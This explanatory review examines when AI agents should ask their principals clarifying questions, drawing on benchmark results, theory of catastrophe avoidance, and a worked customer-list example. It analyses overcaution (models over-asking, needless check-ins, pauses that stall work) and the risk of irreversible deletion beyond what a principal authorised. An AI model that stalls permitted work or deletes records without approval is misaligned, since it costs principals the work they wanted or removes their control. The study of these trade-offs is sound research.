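| Value-of-information test | The expected gain from an answer exceeds the cost of asking | Errors in the agent's own estimates, and often the value of later questions |
| Trigger before irreversible steps | The next step can't be undone | Reversible work wasted on a wrong guess |
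| Question budget | Whenever it likes, up to a fixed number of questions | How many questions the task needs |
| Learned policy | When training has taught it to | Anything the training reward doesn't count |

The value-of-information test comes closest to the right calculation, but it is hard to carry out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, treat this test as the ideal and list three drawbacks of asking: interruption, delay, and lost trust when an agent asks too much. They measure the benefit of questions but leave quantifying the drawbacks to future work.

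A rule to ask before irreversible steps is simpler, since the agent only has to recognise such steps. If that is the only rule, though, the first question comes very late. The assistant would choose the guests, draft their invitations by name and plan the seating, then learn just before sending that it had the wrong guests.

An agent that can ask only a limited number of questions has to compare each one with those it may want to ask later. Suppose the assistant has one question left. Asking about the address format now would be worth 2 units, but there is an even chance that it will later need to ask about deleting records, which would be worth 20. Saving the question is worth 10 units on average, so the assistant should guess the format. It should become more willing to ask as the task nears its end, because an unused question is worth nothing.

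A learned policy depends on what the training rewards. Trinh and colleagues, who built the benchmark with planted gaps, trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. They scored it on precision (the share of its questions that hit a real gap) and recall (the share of the gaps it asked about), combined as

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If it finds 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions address one, it scores 14.5%. Training improved both the model's questions and the share of tasks it completed, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. The score gives every gap the same weight, which is reasonable in the benchmark because any unresolved gap there spoils the task. But an assistant trained this way would have no more reason to ask about deleting customers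 than about the date format.

### Asking the principal or looking it up

Often the agent can find missing information without asking the principal. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified the missing information in 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks. In 89.1% of them it concerned the world, such as the contents of a database or the company's rules, and in 10.9% it concerned the user. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller wants a later flight. The agent has to ask the traveller what "later" means, or it may book the wrong flight, but it would waste the traveller's time by also asking for the ticket number, which is in the airline's system.

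Their program chooses between asking, looking up and acting. It writes down several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, for each, how likely it would be to take each possible next action. It then splits its uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

Suppose the assistant has two equally likely interpretations of "them". If it would certainly invite 400 people under one and 1,200 under the other, it has one bit of uncertainty, all from disagreement between the interpretations, so it should ask the principal which is right. If instead it considers two email addresses for the same customer equally likely under either interpretation, it also has one bit of uncertainty, but all of it lies within the interpretations. Asking about the guest list wouldn't help, so the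 assistant should look up the address.

If the disagreement exceeds one threshold, the program asks the user. If it doesn't, but the remaining uncertainty exceeds a second threshold, the program looks for evidence. Otherwise it acts. With a small language model, it completed 28.2% of tasks on average, about 4.6 points more than the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. Most tasks still failed, so choosing the right source of information was only part of the problem for a model of that size.

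The 89% figure will not hold everywhere, because a customer-service agent works with a database designed to answer most of its questions. The two thresholds also don't account for the stakes. The split is too strict, because facts about the world can also be evidence of a goal. For example, an assistant can infer a good deal about what the principal meant from the fact that a room has 450 seats. The program asks first when the goal is unclear, because what to look up may depend on the goal. That makes sense if the search is long, but not when the assistant can check the booking in a few seconds.

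### When a mistake may be permanent

Most theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the agent consult a mentor.

In their model, the agent meets T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its chance of getting through the whole task is their product:

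μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own chance. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as tasks get longer. This is a demanding standard, because even tiny risks add up over many steps.

The agent has to learn something about situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Specifically, using the advice for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two.

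Even with this assumption, they prove that any agent whose share of questions shrinks to zero will, in some cases, have regret that approaches 1. In those cases, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows in advance which situations it will meet.

The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, so that learning the right action in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose a task has a million steps and 30,000 sections, with two possible actions at each step, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 29,000 sections get no question, so the agent can only guess there. If L is 1, each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes nearly half a million wrong guesses, so it has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

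The result holds however complex the mentor's rule is. If the agent knows that the rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both regret and the share of questions can shrink to zero. The proof covers two cases. In the first, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a good learner can make even if an opponent picks every situation. In the second, the class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations the rules can label in every possible way, and the situations arrive with enough randomness that an opponent can't choose them exactly.

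The agent that achieves this keeps a weight on each candidate rule and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random moments. It acts on those weights in familiar situations, but asks first if the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the familiarity test keeps the risk from each mistake small. In the customer list example, an assistant with permission to delete one customer who last replied in 2015 could delete a similar customer, but would ask about a third who had an unpaid invoice.

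An agent could also avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards. In one example, an agent chooses between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't learn by experimenting, because its first choice is irreversible, but it can find out which action is better by asking once. They prove that, under similar conditions, an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks for help at a shrinking share of steps, without anyone resetting its environment.

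The share of questions may shrink very slowly. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, it falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the task and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If n is 1, a task has to be 10,000 times as long for the share to fall to a tenth. If n is 10, it has to be 10²² times as long. These are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may need far fewer questions in practice. But Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use. The agent has to measure perfectly how familiar a situation is, which nobody knows how to do. The mentor must also answer every question and never change their rule, whereas principals are sometimes unavailable and sometimes change their minds.

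*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) is an early experimental study of this problem in simulated robots. A robot arm that knocks a peg off the table can't get it back, so in ordinary training a person has to watch and step in. The study's robot learns to estimate its chance of recovering by itself, and calls for help when that estimate is below 50%. It also learns to avoid states it can't leave.

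The person who resets the robot also tells it which states were recoverable. The robot could have recovered from every state before the point of no return and from none after it, so the person can find that point by repeatedly halving the record, which takes at most 17 labels for 100,000 steps. On two object-handling tasks, the robot called for help about 100 times in 3 million steps, up to 15 times less often than robots trained by earlier methods. In a maze, it learned to treat every area off the route to its goal as a trap, including areas it could have left. This did no harm in the maze, but an assistant with the same habit would ask before many harmless steps.

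The robot asks for help once it estimates that it is already stuck, rather than as it approaches the edge. This is good enough when a person can correct the mistake by putting the peg back on the table. An assistant that asked for help only after deleting records without a backup would be asking too late.

### How often models ask

Pu and colleagues made 285 unclear tasks by removing details from complete instructions. They ran each model with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. Gulati and colleagues took tasks from this set to test the timing of answers. In a separate test, they let three models decide whether to ask questions in 300 sessions on office tasks with missing information. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

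| Model | Short tool tasks (Pu) | Programming (Pu) | Office tasks (Pu) | Office tasks (Gulati) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The ranking is nearly the same throughout, but the rates vary widely. Claude asked in 79% of runs in one study and 23% in the other, although both sets of office tasks come from the same benchmark. The studies used different tasks from it and different set-ups. How often a model asks evidently depends on the tasks and set-up as well as on the model, so a developer can't rely on a rate measured in somebody else's test.

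In the 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. That is fair for questions about the goal, because the answers lost value quickly in their tests with supplied answers. But they also report that an answer about which data to use stays valuable until about halfway, so GPT-5.2's timing was reasonable for those questions.

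Gulati and colleagues also describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which is harder to accept. Every task lacked some information, yet GPT-5.2 asked no questions in 48 of its 100 sessions. The agents could have worked out some of the missing details, so they didn't need to ask in every session, but the study doesn't show that they should have asked in fewer than 52% of them. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%, although Claude never asked more than one question in a session and GPT-5.2 asked up to five. The researchers suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than the number, but they note that the two models differ in many other ways.

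Questions did help in the larger study. On the short tool tasks, access to the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 42% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 47% to 78%. Both models had solved all of these tasks with complete instructions, so they still failed about a quarter of the tasks when they had to ask for missing details. Pu and colleagues also noticed that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than leaving the detail out. The agent often made a confident wrong guess about what the phrase meant, whereas a missing detail may alert it to the gap. The word "them" in the message about the customer list is vague in the same way.

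The benchmark by Trinh and colleagues is harder because the agent must resolve several gaps in each task.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

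On programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask, against 67% to 85% with full information.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the drop to poor judgement about when to ask, but much of it is expected when an agent needs to ask several questions and misses some. If Opus finds each gap 61% of the time and a task has four, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, which raises the figure to about 36%, close to the 39.3% that Opus achieved. A model that found 90% of the gaps would find all four in about 66% of attempts, so a moderate improvement in noticing gaps should greatly increase the share of finished tasks.

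Newer models have improved rapidly. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the best result at around 30%. On the benchmark's current leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. These are apparently percentages of tasks solved within three attempts. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but 24% in the text beside it. Even measured from 38.3, the best score has doubled.

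The leaderboard doesn't show whether these models would ask for help unprompted, because Trinh and colleagues tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself. The scores for finished tasks also give little indication of how many needless questions a model asked.

### Asking too much

In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, November 2026), a recent model asked a great many questions. Yang and Wang had language models turn written briefs into exact specifications for software that designs mechanical parts. Of the 50 briefs, 40 were complete, 7 lacked a necessary fact, and 3 described impossible problems that the model should refuse.

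When GPT-6.1-Sol couldn't ask questions, it handled 44 briefs correctly and delivered wrong specifications for the other 6. When it could ask a simulated engineer, it handled all 50 correctly but asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs that were already complete. Only one of the six briefs it had previously gotten wrong was complete. Claude Opus 5.5 asked 7 questions and got 46 briefs right. Two of its four errors were guesses about a missing load, which a question would have prevented, and the other two were unit mix-ups.

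Yang and Wang then had GPT-6.1-Sol label where each value in its specification came from, and let it ask only about values it had labelled as assumptions. The model asked 6 questions, none of them on complete briefs, and got 47 results right. The restriction removed 53 questions and lost three correct results, or about one for every 18 questions removed.

The value of the extra questions depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. In the customer-list example, a question takes 1 unit of effort and a wrong result is 20 units worse than a right one, so the 53 questions would take 53 units of effort and the three more correct results would be worth 60. Even this much asking would be slightly worthwhile. A mistake could be far worse for a part that has to carry a load, and one of the wrong specifications left the part with almost no support. But the difference of three comes from a single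 run of each version, and the simulated engineer answered every question correctly and without tiring. Yang and Wang also didn't check whether the briefs already answered the 45 questions, so some may have been reasonable requests for confirmation.

Developers can change how often a model asks questions by telling it how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting for questions, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Asking questions raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one. The 124 questions to the busy user raised progress by about 0.13 points each, and the additional 142 to the waiting user by about half that, which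 suggests that the model dropped the less useful questions first.

Some developers also publish general instructions about asking. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic discourages needless check-ins. During long autonomous work, it wants Claude to find ways to ask people questions without stopping, and to keep its choices clear and reversible in the meantime. It considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI, in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the drawbacks of asking. Neither company gives a numerical threshold, so the model still has to judge the stakes and its own uncertainty.

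### A combined policy for the customer list

The five kinds of policy can cover each other's gaps. Suppose the principal sends the message about the customer list at nine on Monday morning, and the invitations have to go out by Friday.

The assistant first notes that it doesn't know who "them" is, what "tidy" includes or how to treat duplicates. Then it spends five minutes looking things up. The room has 450 seats, which makes it about 70% likely that "them" means active customers. Last year's invitation shows who signs, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. It also finds that the firm has no backup of the customer records.

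The guest list affects most of the later work and the principal is still at their desk, so the assistant asks about it straight away:

- The room seats 450, so I plan to invite the 400 customers who bought something in the past year. Is that right?
- Should anyone else come?
- If I can't reach you by noon on Friday, may I send those 400 invitations anyway?

The questions are on separate lines because Pu and colleagues found that agents often packed several questions into one, which the researchers counted as a fault.

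Before the reply arrives, the assistant saves the original records, merges the obvious duplicates and drafts the invitation, which it would do whoever the guests are. It also filters a copy of the list using its best guess. When it finds two people at one company with the same surname, it leaves both in, adds the case to a list of small questions and carries on. It sends that list once, at lunchtime, and leaves out any question whose answer wouldn't change what it does.

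Before the invitations go out, the assistant shows the principal the number of guests and five of the names it has left out, and waits for approval. It does this even if it feels sure, because it may be wrong and the principal now has an actual list to react to. The principal would see at this point that Hartmann was missing. The assistant needs separate approval to delete the lapsed customers' records, since the principal has only agreed not to invite them. It should also offer to make a backup first.

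The principal receives four messages in all. If each takes 1 unit of effort, the total is 4 units, less than the 6 units the assistant would lose on average by guessing the guest list alone.

The policy stalls the task if the principal leaves at five past nine and doesn't reply for two weeks. The assistant can finish all the reversible work by Monday afternoon, but every remaining step needs the principal's approval.

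Waiting is still the right choice for the deletion, since the firm loses little if the old records stay for another fortnight. But waiting past Friday to send the invitations amounts to deciding not to hold the event. In the earlier example, inviting the 400 without checking first was worth 4 units on average. Inviting nobody is worth zero, or less if the firm has already paid for the room. A rule of always pausing before sending therefore gives the worse result here.

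The third line of the first message was meant to prevent this, but it works only if the principal answered it before leaving. Otherwise, the assistant should look for someone else who can decide, such as the sales manager. Rules about when to ask can't help an agent that has nobody to ask, and Plaut and colleagues leave the case of an unavailable mentor to future research.

If the assistant can't reach anyone by Friday, it can reasonably invite the 400 active customers, unless it has been told not to send anything without approval. The principal asked for invitations, both main readings of the request include those customers, and the firm can still invite the others later. Deleting the records would not be reasonable, because the principal never clearly asked for that and nobody could restore them.
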